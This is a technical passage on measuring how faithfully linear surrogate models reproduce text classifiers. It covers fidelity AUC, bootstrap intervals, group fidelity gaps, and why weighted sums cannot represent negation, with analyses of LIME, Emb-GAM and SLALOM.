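AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to each of the surrogate's logits in the five-text example makes every decision positive but leaves the fidelity AUC at 0.83. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 on the original logits raises agreement to 4 out of 5 and also leaves the AUC unchanged. No threshold gives 5 out of 5, because C scores below D.

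Fidelity AUC doesn't measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, because it depends only on how the surrogate ranks inputs. A surrogate that outputs 0.99 wherever the classifier outputs 0.60 can have a perfect fidelity AUC. Fidelity AUC also discards the classifier's margins, as a fit to hard decisions does.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) shows that a surrogate can rank items well and still make many positive decisions that the classifier did not. White fitted a linear surrogate to classifiers' decisions on five multi-label datasets. When the classifier was a set of random forests, the fidelity AUC was 0.984 on an image dataset and 0.981 on a genomics dataset. Precision, the share of the surrogate's positive decisions that the classifier had also made, was only 0.55 and 0.36.

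A better threshold would help, but not always enough. If negatives outnumber positives by twenty to one, a threshold that accepts every positive and just 2% of the negatives still produces 0.4 false positives for each true positive. Precision is then 71%, even though the AUC is at least 0.98. Rare positives make precision look worse and agreement look better, while AUC stays the same.

On the Enron emails, White's only text dataset, the AUC was higher, at about 0.99, and precision was 0.85 to 0.90. However, none of the six classifiers was a neural network, and White fitted and scored the surrogate on the same items, as the paper acknowledges. With 1,001 word features and an average of only 64 positive examples per label, the surrogate could easily overfit, so its fidelity on new emails could be much lower.

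### No gap in performance, but many disagreements

For example, a test set might contain five positive and five negative reviews. The classifier misclassifies one review of each kind, and the surrogate misclassifies a different one of each kind. Both models output a logit of 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". Of the 25 pairs of a positive and a negative review, each model ranks 16 correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, so each has an AUC of (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. The AUC gap is zero and the accuracies are equal, yet the models disagree on four of the ten reviews, and the fidelity AUC is only 0.60.

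With two classes, a surrogate that agrees with the classifier on 95% of texts must have an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the classifier's, because only texts on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ. Similar accuracy, however, doesn't imply high agreement.

This also happens, to a moderate degree, with real text classifiers. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted linear surrogates to the decisions of fine-tuned language models, using 16 yes-or-no features read from each classifier's internal activations. On 600 held-out comments, the toxic-language classifier was 85.5% accurate and its surrogate 84.3%. Their accuracies differed by only 1.2 points, but they disagreed on 9.5% of the comments. The surrogate was right on 25 comments that the classifier got wrong, and wrong on 32 that the classifier got right, so these disagreements nearly cancelled out in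 the accuracy scores.

The gap can even be negative. On spam messages, the same kind of surrogate was 98.3% accurate and the classifier 98.0%, but being more accurate than the classifier doesn't make it a better surrogate.

### A confidence interval for a paired AUC difference

Suppose the classifier has an AUC of 0.94 on the true labels and the surrogate 0.91. The gap of 0.03 comes from a finite set of texts, and a different set would give a different gap. Both models score the same texts, though, so a sample with many ambiguous reviews tends to lower both AUCs together. The variance of the difference takes this into account:

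Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

If two AUCs differ by 0.03, each has a standard error of 0.02, and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the gap is 0.009 and its 95% confidence interval is 0.012 to 0.048. Treating the AUCs as independent would widen the interval to −0.025 to 0.085, which includes zero, so a real gap could be mistaken for noise.

The bootstrap estimates this interval without any formula for the covariance:

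1. Draw n texts from the test set with replacement, keeping each text's label and both scores together.
2. Compute both AUCs on the drawn texts, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

To compare two AUCs, *pROC*, a widely used R package, resamples the data 2,000 times by default, keeping the original numbers of positive and negative cases. It then tests the difference between the AUCs by dividing it by the standard deviation of the resampled differences. DeLong's test needs no resampling. According to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, it estimates the variances and covariance of the two AUCs from comparisons of positive with negative cases. The same methods can compare the fidelity AUCs of two surrogates, with the classifier's decisions in place of the true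 labels.

According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's test assumes that both models are fixed and that the test cases are independent of the training data. A surrogate fitted to the test texts violates the independence assumption. Even when that assumption holds, the interval covers only the choice of test texts, not how much the surrogate would change with other query texts or how much the result would change with another classifier. For example, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model's surrogates had an R² 0.017 higher than an analyst's, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.018. The interval widened to 0.012 to 0.022 when the resampling drew whole models.

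Ordinary resampling also assumes that the texts are independent. A test set with twenty reviews by each of fifty critics holds less information than a thousand reviews by different people, so the resampling should draw critics rather than individual reviews. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* studied repeated diagnostic tests of the same animals and found that the ordinary bootstrap works only when differences between subjects are negligible.

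Bootstrapping a very small test set can also hide the uncertainty in a perfect AUC. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 on ten texts that broke a rule and five that complied. Bootstrapping those fifteen texts would give an interval from 1 to 1, because every resample containing both kinds is also perfectly separated. The paper's interval for accuracy, which uses a method that can handle a perfect score, goes down to 0.80.

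### Eshbaugh's linearity score

Eshbaugh uses R² to measure how linear a network itself is. The linearity score λ(f) of a network f is the R² between its outputs and those of the linear surrogate with the smallest mean squared error over the inputs. A score near 1 means that the network behaves almost like a weighted sum on those inputs, however complicated its internals are.

The study computed this score for small neural networks on three regression tasks. One task was synthetic, with a single input x between −4 and 4 and the target x·sin(x) plus a little noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on the target, but its linearity score was −0.01. The function has the same value at x and −x, so any upward slope on one side cancels a downward slope on the other, and the best straight line is flat. A single squared or absolute-value feature could have captured part of this function, so a score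 of zero doesn't mean that the network is hard to explain.

The medical insurance network has a linearity score of 0.92, but its surrogate has an R² of 0.67 on the true costs, lower than that of the label-trained linear model. If the variance of the network's predictions is about 87% of the variance of the costs, matching its R² of 0.87, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could have an R² on the true costs anywhere from about 0.6 to almost 1. The result depends on whether the surrogate's departures from the network add to the network's errors, as they mostly did in Eshbaugh's example, or offset them.

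In the third task, California house prices, a single surrogate produced both outcomes. It was about equally faithful to the network for the middle incomes used in training and for the highest incomes. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error on the true prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. At the highest incomes, the surrogate was more accurate, with an error of 0.84 compared with 0.93. Presumably the network extrapolated badly beyond its training data and the surrogate reproduced only part of the resulting error.

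These results support Eshbaugh's conclusion that fidelity measures alignment with a model, not with the task. But they come from three small regression networks on numerical data, one of them chosen to be as nonlinear as possible. They don't show what linearity scores are typical for text classifiers, which have thousands of features and whose outputs people usually turn into decisions.

### Fidelity can differ between groups

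Average fidelity can also be high when the surrogate is poor for one group of inputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four tabular datasets about income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset and explained both with local methods, including LIME, and with two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model. A generalized additive model sums one curve per feature, so it includes the weighted sum as a special case. Their main measure was average fidelity minus fidelity in the group where it was lowest, with groups defined by sex or race.

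For the global surrogates, this gap ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points of agreement. The largest gap was for the additive model of the neural network on the bar exam data, where the tree's gap was 11.5 points. No gap exceeded 1.5 points on the other three datasets. The bar exam data had five racial groups, while the other datasets had two groups each. A worst-group gap tends to rise with the number of groups, partly because small groups give noisy estimates.

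The size of the gap between groups also depended on the measure. For a tree explaining the logistic regression on the intensive care data, agreement differed between the sexes by 1.2 points and fidelity AUC by 8.1. The least faithfully explained group was not always the minority. Giving each group equal weight when fitting the trees did not reliably close the gaps.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that the difference between two groups' average predictions is the same for the classifier and its surrogate exactly when the surrogate's average error is the same in both groups. An unpenalised least-squares surrogate with 0/1 word features always meets this condition on the texts used for fitting if the groups are the texts with and without a particular word. In the four-word example, its errors on the reviews containing "horror" average zero, although each of them is 0.5 in one direction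 or the other. Average error is thus nearly useless for judging how well a bag-of-words surrogate handles the texts that contain a given word. Agreement, R² or mean absolute error on those texts will reveal the problem.

### What a report on a surrogate should contain

Before interpreting any weights, a reader needs to know the surrogate's fidelity on texts that the analyst did not use to fit it or to choose its penalty. The analyst should report the agreement rate alongside the rate for a constant answer, and R² on logits if they are available. Fidelity AUC is also useful when the threshold is arbitrary. *Context-Adaptive Inference* has a similar checklist for local explanations, which also includes the surrogate's penalty settings, its sensitivity to random seeds and its known failures.

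The report should also include a label-trained linear model with the same features, both for its accuracy and for how often it agrees with the classifier. Gao and colleagues come close to this. They kept the 16 features of each surrogate and refitted the weights to the true labels:

| Task | Agreement with classifier: constant answer | Agreement: surrogate | Agreement: refitted to labels | Classifier's errors reproduced: surrogate | Errors reproduced: refitted to labels |
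| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 56.2% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 39 of 57 | 36 of 57 |
| Formality | 51.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 24 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 21 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 62 of 87 | 60 of 87 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 75.0% | 75.2% | 37 of 67 | 38 of 67 |

On three of the six tasks, the weights fitted to the labels agreed with the classifier slightly more often than the weights fitted to the classifier itself. The classifiers were mostly right, so the two targets were nearly the same, and high agreement isn't evidence that the surrogates' weights capture anything peculiar to these classifiers. The classifiers' errors would provide the clearest evidence, but the surrogates reproduced 186 of 281 errors and the models refitted to the labels reproduced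 179, too small a difference to support a conclusion. The refitted models also had an advantage over an ordinary label-trained baseline, because their features came from the classifier's activations and the researchers had selected them using its decisions.

Finally, a report should give fidelity by slice, because a surrogate can agree with the classifier on 95% of all texts but on only half of a slice that makes up a tenth of them. Obvious slices are texts containing a negator, very short texts, each main topic or source, texts near the classifier's threshold, and the classifier's errors where labels exist. Choosing the slices before looking at the results prevents a search for the most flattering or damaging one. Each slice also needs its size and an interval, because agreement on 32 of 40 texts is compatible with a true rate from 65% to 90%. None of these fidelity measures shows how the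 two models respond when someone removes a word, which requires deletion tests.

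## Why a weighted sum cannot represent logical inversion

In a weighted sum, a word adds the same amount to the logit of every text that contains it. But "not" turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into mild praise, so a classifier that handles negation correctly must lower its score in the first case and raise it in the second. No set of word weights can do both, however many query texts the analyst collects. The loss of fidelity depends on how often the texts contain a negator, so overall fidelity can be high even when the surrogate is wrong about every negated text.

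### Four phrases that no weights can fit

Suppose a classifier scores "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. A surrogate that makes the same four decisions needs an intercept b and three weights that satisfy these conditions:

- "good": b + w(good) > 0
- "not good": b + w(good) + w(not) < 0
- "bad": b + w(bad) < 0
- "not bad": b + w(bad) + w(not) > 0

A weighted sum can classify both "good" and "not good" correctly only if w(not) is negative, because adding it must bring a positive total below zero. It can classify both "bad" and "not bad" correctly only if w(not) is positive, so it cannot classify all four correctly. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because that only changes b, and the argument holds for every b.

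The surrogate can still match three of the four decisions. With an intercept of 0 and weights of 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −1.5 for "not", it gets only "not bad" wrong. Its ranking of the four phrases is worse than this 75% agreement suggests, with a fidelity AUC of 0.5 whatever the weights. The score for "good" minus the score for "bad" always equals the score for "not good" minus the score for "not bad", so a surrogate that ranks "good" and "bad" correctly must rank their negations the wrong way round. Similarly, if it correctly ranks "good" above "not good", it must wrongly rank "bad" above "not bad".

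The pattern is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the phrase is negative when it either contains "bad" instead of "good" or contains "not", but not both.

The proof holds only if "not" reverses the classifier's decision for both "good" and "bad". Suppose a classifier gives "good" a logit of 2, "not good" −1, "bad" −2 and "not bad" −0.2, so "not bad" is still classified as negative. A surrogate with weights of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −3 for "not" matches all four decisions, but it gives "not bad" a logit of −5 instead of −0.2.

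### Single-word terms and interactions

To measure how much of a classifier a weighted sum can reproduce, one can split the classifier's output into parts that depend on single words and parts that depend on combinations. Let x be +1 if a word is present and −1 if it is absent. Any function of two words then has the form

f = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

because four coefficients are enough to match the outputs for four combinations. With n words there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ terms, one for every set of words. Each term multiplies the x values of its set by a coefficient c_S. O'Donnell (2021), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents this as the Fourier expansion of f. The terms for two or more words are the interactions.

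Now suppose that every word is present in half of the texts, independently of the others. Different terms are then uncorrelated, and the mean squared error of a weighted sum b + Σwᵢxᵢ splits into three pieces:

(c₀ − b)² + Σ(cᵢ − wᵢ)² + the sum of c_S² over all sets of two or more words

The best fit sets b to c₀ and each wᵢ to cᵢ, which removes the first two pieces and leaves the third untouched. It keeps exactly the single-word terms. The variance of f is the sum of all the squared coefficients except c₀², so

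R² = (sum of c_S² over single words) / (sum of c_S² over all non-empty sets)

O'Donnell's name for a squared coefficient is Fourier weight. R² is therefore the share of the classifier's variance that lies on single words.

For example, the four-word classifier from the section on fitting subtracts an extra 2 when "funny" and "horror" occur together. Its single-word coefficients are 1 for "great", −1 for "dull", 0.25 for "funny" and −0.75 for "horror". These are half the least-squares weights because x changes by 2 when a word appears. The squares of the coefficients add up to 2.625. The interaction between "funny" and "horror" has a coefficient of −0.5, whose square adds 0.25, so the weighted sum's R² is 2.625/2.875, or about 0.91.

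Researchers in different fields have derived these coefficients under different names. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, proved that the best linear fit is the only linear function with the same average value as f and the same average effect of each variable. The surrogate's weight for a word is therefore the average change in the classifier's output from adding that word, over all combinations of the other words. In game theory this average is the Banzhaf power index, which measures how much a player changes a coalition's worth by joining it, averaged equally over all coalitions of the other players. Engineers designing switching circuits in the 1960s knew equivalent numbers as Chow parameters. Chow had proved in 1961 that they uniquely identify any function that thresholding a weighted sum can reproduce. Other functions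 can have the same parameters as one another. For example, XOR and its negation both have single-word coefficients of zero, so their best linear fits are the same.

Hammer and Holzman also give a shortcut for 0/1 features. In the best linear fit, a product of k word features with coefficient a adds a/2^(k−1) to the weight of each of those words. The product of "funny" and "horror" has coefficient −2, so it lowers each word's weight by 1. The weight of "funny" falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and that of "horror" from −0.5 to −1.5, which matches the least-squares weights found earlier.

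A zero weight doesn't mean that a word has no effect. Hammer and Holzman work through this function of five variables:

f = 8 − x₁ + 5x₂ − x₁x₅ + 4x₃x₅ − 6x₂x₄x₅ + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄

The best linear fit to f gives x₅ a weight of −0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 0, although switching x₅ on changes f by anything from −7 to +4, depending on the other variables. The weight is zero because these changes average to zero, as the effects of "not" do over "good" and "bad".

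Real words rarely occur in half of all texts. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) builds on earlier work that allows each variable its own probability of being present, as long as the variables are independent. Once each 0/1 feature is centred on its probability, the best linear fit still keeps the single-word terms, and R² is still their share of the variance. However, the average effect of adding a word now weights each combination of other words by how often it occurs. This gives "funny" its weight of 1.5 − 2q when a share q of the texts contain "horror". If words are correlated, as they always are to some extent in real text, the terms overlap and the best linear fit can absorb part of an interaction.

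### AND, majority and XOR

Some interactions reduce a linear surrogate's fidelity more than others. The table compares three rules that output either +1 or −1, where each word appears in half of the texts.

| Rule | R² of the best linear fit | Fidelity AUC of that fit | Best agreement any weighted sum can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND of 2 words (positive only if both are present) | 0.67 | 1 | 100% |
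| AND of 5 words | 0.16 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of 3 words | 0.75 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of very many words | 0.64 | 1 | 100% |
| XOR of 2 words | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |

The words in AND and majority interact, but each word always shifts the output in the same direction, and a weighted sum with a suitable threshold reproduces every decision. In XOR, a single word has no average effect in either direction, so the linear fit explains none of the variance. The AND figures come from O'Donnell's formula, which gives an R² of k/(2ᵏ − 1) for k words. For majority, O'Donnell shows that the share of variance explained by single words falls steadily towards 2/π, about 0.64, as the number of words grows.

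That limit applies to many classifiers besides majority. If a classifier calls half of the texts positive and no single word has a large coefficient, R² on its decisions can't be much above 2/π, even for a surrogate that reproduces every decision, because a sum of many small contributions can't reproduce the jump from −1 to +1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* proves this bound with an error term proportional to the largest single-word coefficient, and *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) tightens the error term to the square of that coefficient. An R² of 0.6 on hard decisions may therefore be close to the highest possible, whereas the same R² on logits would leave 40% of the variation unexplained.

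*A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (Fang and Wang, 2026) proves that any rule that thresholds a weighted sum has at least 0.551 of its Fourier weight on the constant and the single words together. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that the minimum is 2/π, but this is still open. For a classifier that calls half of the texts positive, the constant is zero, so if R² on its decisions is below 0.551, no thresholded weighted sum of the same words can reproduce them all. The AND of five words also satisfies the bound, because it is nearly always negative and most of its weight is on the constant.

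### When one text in ten is negated

A linear fit to XOR explains none of the variation in the output only when both inputs are evenly split, and negators appear in fewer than half of texts. Suppose each text contains one opinion word, positive or negative with equal probability, and 10% of the texts of each kind also contain a negator. Let p be +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative word. The classifier outputs p for texts without a negator and −p for texts with one.

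The best weight for p is the average of p times the output, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The best weight for the negator is 0, because it lowers as many outputs as it raises. The surrogate is therefore 0.8p, which is off by 0.2 on ordinary texts and by 1.8 on negated ones. Its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. The classifier's output has a variance of 1, so R² is 0.64, which equals the majority limit only by coincidence.

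In each of the classifier's two classes, 90% of the texts have no negator. The fidelity AUC is based on pairs of texts, one from each class. In 81% of pairs, neither text has a negator, and the surrogate ranks them correctly. In 18%, exactly one has a negator and the scores tie, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining 1%, both have a negator, and the surrogate ranks them incorrectly. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the agreement rate is also 90%.

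Among the negated texts alone, the surrogate gives 0.8 to every text the classifier calls negative and −0.8 to every text it calls positive. The fidelity AUC there is 0, agreement is 0% and R² is −2.24. The same calculation for other shares of negated texts gives:

| Share of texts with a negator | R² | Fidelity AUC, all texts | Fidelity AUC, negated texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0 |
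| 5% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 50%, the weight for p is also zero, and the surrogate gives every text the same score. Below that, the overall figures mostly measure how rare negation is. A reader who sees an AUC of 0.99 and a weight of zero for "not" might conclude that the classifier ignores the word, when the classifier reverses its decision every time the word occurs.

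People probably write "not good" more often than "not bad". If 80% of the negated texts contain a positive word, the best weight for the negator falls to −1.12 and the weight for p rises to 0.87. The surrogate now gets "not good" right but gives "not bad" a score of −1.99, where the classifier outputs 1. Agreement rises to 98% overall and to 80% among negated texts, and R² rises to 0.76. The agreement figures don't show that the fidelity AUC among negated texts is still 0. All of these texts contain the negator, so its weight shifts their scores equally and can't change their order.

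The failure is also less severe in longer reviews. Suppose a review contains five independent opinion words, the classifier adds them up, and in 10% of reviews a negator reverses one of the five. The best linear fit then has an R² of 0.92. Among the negated reviews, its scores correlate with the classifier's at 0.6, because four of the five words still count in the usual direction. The surrogate gives the wrong sign only to the phrase that contains the negator, so the problem is much easier to see in one-sentence texts.

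### What LIME makes of a product of words

A local surrogate can give "not" a negative weight in one review and a positive weight in another, so it avoids the contradiction between "not good" and "not bad". But it is still a weighted sum, so any interaction between words within a single review must either be absorbed into the individual word weights or remain as approximation error.

Mardaoui and Garreau calculated where LIME puts it. They considered a function that equals 1 if a shortened version of the review still contains all of p chosen words, and 0 otherwise. The result depends on αₚ, which is the probability that all p words survive the deletions if every variant counts equally. In a long review αₚ is close to 1/(p + 1). Independent deletion of half the words would make it 1/2ᵖ, but LIME first draws the number of words to delete, so words tend to survive or disappear together. For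 long reviews, their formula for the weight of each chosen word simplifies to

(αₚ − αₚ₊₁)/(α₁ − α₂) ≈ 6/((p + 1)(p + 2))

and the other words get weights close to zero. A single word receives its full effect of 1, two words receive 0.5 each, and three receive 0.3 each. Hammer and Holzman's formula gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Mardaoui and Garreau also show that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations of each function, which extends the formula to small decision trees. Their example tree returns 1 if "food" is present or if both "about" and "everything" are. Written with products, the tree is food + about × everything − food × about × everything. With equally weighted variants, "food" gets a weight of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The exact formulas closely matched 100 runs of LIME with default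 settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME explains such trees meaningfully, giving large weights to the words that decide the outcome.

This conclusion doesn't hold for every small tree, as negation shows. Take a review containing "not" and "good", and a classifier that outputs 1 if only "good" remains, −1 if both words remain, and 0 if "good" is gone. This function is good − 2 × good × not. Adding the explanations of its two terms gives "not" a weight of −1 and "good" a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. These weights make "good" look irrelevant, although deleting it from the full review changes the output from −1 to 0. LIME's default bandwidth, which gives more weight to variants with few deletions, changes the weights to about −0.3 for "good" and −1.3 for "not". "Good" then looks mildly negative, as it is in this review.

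The tabular version of LIME has similar problems. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a feature's weight can cancel to zero at certain bandwidths, and that explanations of tree-based models can contain misleading artefacts. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) uses Mardaoui and Garreau's result to derive an explicit formula for LIME's weights on a neural text classifier with a single attention layer. The formula predicts LIME's weights, but it doesn't show whether a weighted sum describes the classifier adequately.

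### Adding "not good" as a feature

A surrogate can represent an interaction if it has a feature for that interaction. One extra feature, "not good", is enough for the four phrases. With an intercept of 0 and weights of 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 2 for "not" and −4 for "not good", the totals are 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −1 for "not good" and 1 for "not bad", as required.

The repair doesn't extend to other words. If "great" also has a weight of 1, this surrogate gives "not great" a score of 3, higher than "great". A more sensible solution sets "not" to 0, "not good" to −2 and "not bad" to 2, but it still scores "not great" the same as "great". In the example with 10% negated texts, suppose we add features for the negated versions of some opinion words, balanced between positive and negative, that make up half of all opinion-word occurrences. R² rises from 0.64 to 0.82, but the surrogate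 still gets the sign wrong on negated texts whose opinion words lack such a feature.

Covering every word quickly becomes expensive. Marichal and Mathonet give the number of terms in a fit that includes all interactions of up to k variables: it is the number of ways to choose at most k of them. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the options look like this:

| Features added to the 10,000 single words | Number of new features |
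| --- | --- |
| One negated version of each word, for any negator up to five words before it | 10,000 |
| Each of ten negators directly before each word | 100,000 |
| The same, with a separate feature for each distance up to five words | 500,000 |
| Every pair of words anywhere in the text | about 50 million |
| Every set of three words anywhere in the text | about 167 billion |

The option that adds the fewest features doubles the vocabulary and keeps the weights readable, but it treats all negators alike and ignores distance within five words. It would count "good" as negated in "not only good but moving". Pairs that ignore position are worse, because "not" and "good" also occur together in "a good plot and not too long". Exact phrases avoid many of these errors, but each word between the negator and the opinion word multiplies the number of possible phrases by 10,000.

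Most of these features are also rare, which makes their weights hard to estimate. If a word occurs in one text in a thousand and follows a negator a tenth of the time, 5,000 query texts contain an average of 0.5 examples of the negated word. The analyst can write extra query texts containing the missing combinations, but has to decide in advance which combinations to test.

Adding a term for every pair of words to the weighted sum still doesn't capture double negation. "Disappoints" is negative, "never disappoints" and "fails to disappoint" are positive, and "never fails to disappoint" is negative. If the verb can also be positive, such as "impress", sentiment is an XOR of three inputs, namely the verb and the two negators. When all eight combinations are equally common, a fit with every single word and every pair has an R² of 0. The loss is smaller when negators are rarer. If each negator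 appears independently in 10% of texts, the single words give an R² of 0.41, adding all pairs raises it to 0.87, and only the three-way interaction can account for the remaining 0.13.

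## How much fidelity is lost with words, embeddings or concepts as features

The fidelity a linear surrogate loses by leaving out interactions between features depends on the classifier and the features. Few studies have measured this loss for neural text classifiers, and they use different data and measures. Some well-known results come from linear models trained on the true labels, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

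### Words and short phrases

White fitted word-based surrogates only to non-neural classifiers. There are few published fidelity figures, especially AUCs, for global bag-of-words surrogates of fine-tuned transformers. Researchers have often fitted rules instead of weights. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes GELPE, which fits a list of rules to a language model's judgements and trades the length of the list against fidelity. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) fits a decision tree to the predictions of BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT. One of the tree's features is the length of the shortest span that contains both entities and a trigger word.

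The accuracies of a linear model and a neural classifier, both trained on labels, give a lower bound on how often the best linear surrogate would match the classifier. Singh and Gao (2022) report in *Emb-GAM* that a linear model of words and phrases was 82.8% accurate on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, while BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, was 92.4% accurate. Even if the two models never erred on the same sentence, they would agree on 75.2% of sentences, so some weighted sum of these features matches BERT at least that often. Their agreement can't exceed 90.4%, but a surrogate fitted to BERT's own outputs might do better.

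There is also a theoretical reason to expect word weights to fit transformers badly. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer can't exactly reproduce a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases. The proof relies on the fact that attention layers combine words by taking weighted averages, with weights that add up to 1. A text that repeats "perfect" ten times therefore gives the same average as "perfect" on its own, whereas in a weighted sum of word counts the word's contribution would be ten times as large. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which give a transformer information about word order.

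Leemann and colleagues also tested standard transformers, which include positional embeddings. They made artificial texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten and drew each label from a logit equal to the sum of the text's word weights. Transformers trained on these labels gave almost the same output however many times a text repeated "perfect", while small fully connected networks reproduced the sum well. They then fitted global surrogates to the logits of BERT and GPT-2. Weighted sums failed to match these logits, even with a separate weight for each word at each position.

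Their alternative, SLALOM, gives every word w two numbers, a value v(w) and an importance s(w):

logit = Σ exp(s(w)) v(w) / Σ exp(s(w))

SLALOM scores a text by averaging the values of its words, with each word weighted by exp(s). Suppose "great" has a value of 4, "dull" −4 and "nice" 2, and exp(s) is 3 for the first two words and 1 for "nice". Then "great" alone scores 4, but "great" and "nice" together score (12 + 2)/4 = 3.5. "Dull" alone scores −4, and adding "nice" raises this to −2.5. Since "nice" lowers one score by 0.5 and raises the other by 1.5, no single weight can describe its effect. When Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM as a local surrogate and removed up to ten words from real texts, it predicted the classifiers' outputs with up to 70% less squared error than the closest competing method.

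Still, the proof rules out only an exact match, so it doesn't show how closely a bag-of-words surrogate would match the transformer on ordinary reviews. It also depends on counting repeated words. A bag of words with 0/1 features gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same score, as the transformer in the proof does. A weighted sum can also reproduce averaging when texts are equally long and all words are equally important, because it can then divide every value by the same number.

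Word scores can explain some simple classifiers with perfect fidelity. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) studies a logistic regression that predicts the impact of research from the average of the word embeddings in an abstract. The abstract's logit is exactly the average of the logits its words would get individually, so word scores reproduce every decision. This works because the classifier itself is linear, unlike BERT.

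### Phrase embeddings

Emb-GAM keeps the weighted sum but uses a language model to supply the features. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into words and short phrases, such as "not", "very" and "not very".
2. Run each phrase through the language model on its own and record its embedding, a vector φ(x) of fixed length.
3. Add up the embeddings of all phrases in the text.
4. Fit a linear model with a single weight vector w to this total.

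Because the model is linear in the sum of the phrase embeddings, the logit is b + Σ w·φ(x), and every phrase has a readable weight, w·φ(x). Singh and Gao need to fit only one coefficient per embedding dimension, or 768 for BERT-base. A separate weight for every three-word phrase in SST-2 would mean fitting 108,800 coefficients. Emb-GAM can also give a sensible weight to a phrase that never occurred in training, which matters because 93% of the three-word phrases in one of the film-review datasets occur only once.

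Singh and Gao fitted Emb-GAM to the true labels, so it is a global label-trained model and not a surrogate. They took the embeddings from a BERT model fine-tuned on the same dataset and measured accuracy on validation texts:

| Dataset | Bag of words and phrases | Emb-GAM, single words only | Emb-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial news, 3 classes | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
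| Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 2 classes | 75.0% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| SST-2, 2 classes | 82.8% | 81.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets, 6 classes | 89.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Emb-GAM closes 60% of the gap between the bag of phrases and BERT on financial news, 53% and 43% on the two sets of film reviews, and only 11% on tweets. With single words it does about as well as the bag of phrases, so its advantage comes from embedding several words together. The advantage also depends on fine-tuning, because with embeddings from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, accuracy fell to 84.1% on financial news and 67.1% on tweets, both below the bag of phrases.

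The remaining errors are mostly on difficult texts. When Singh and Gao used Emb-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average, roughly a tenth of the gap between the two models.

None of these numbers measures fidelity. Given their accuracies on SST-2, Emb-GAM and BERT could agree on anywhere from 79.3% to 94.5% of examples. Changing only the fourth step, to fit w to BERT's logits instead of the labels, would turn Emb-GAM into a surrogate.

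### Single embedding dimensions

Another option is to treat each dimension of a text's embedding as a feature. Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, did this with ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, without fine-tuning it. A genetic algorithm evolved formulas that combine some of the 768 dimensions by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to give one logit per class. Khorshidi and colleagues call the formulas surrogates but fitted them to the true labels, so the results again measure accuracy.

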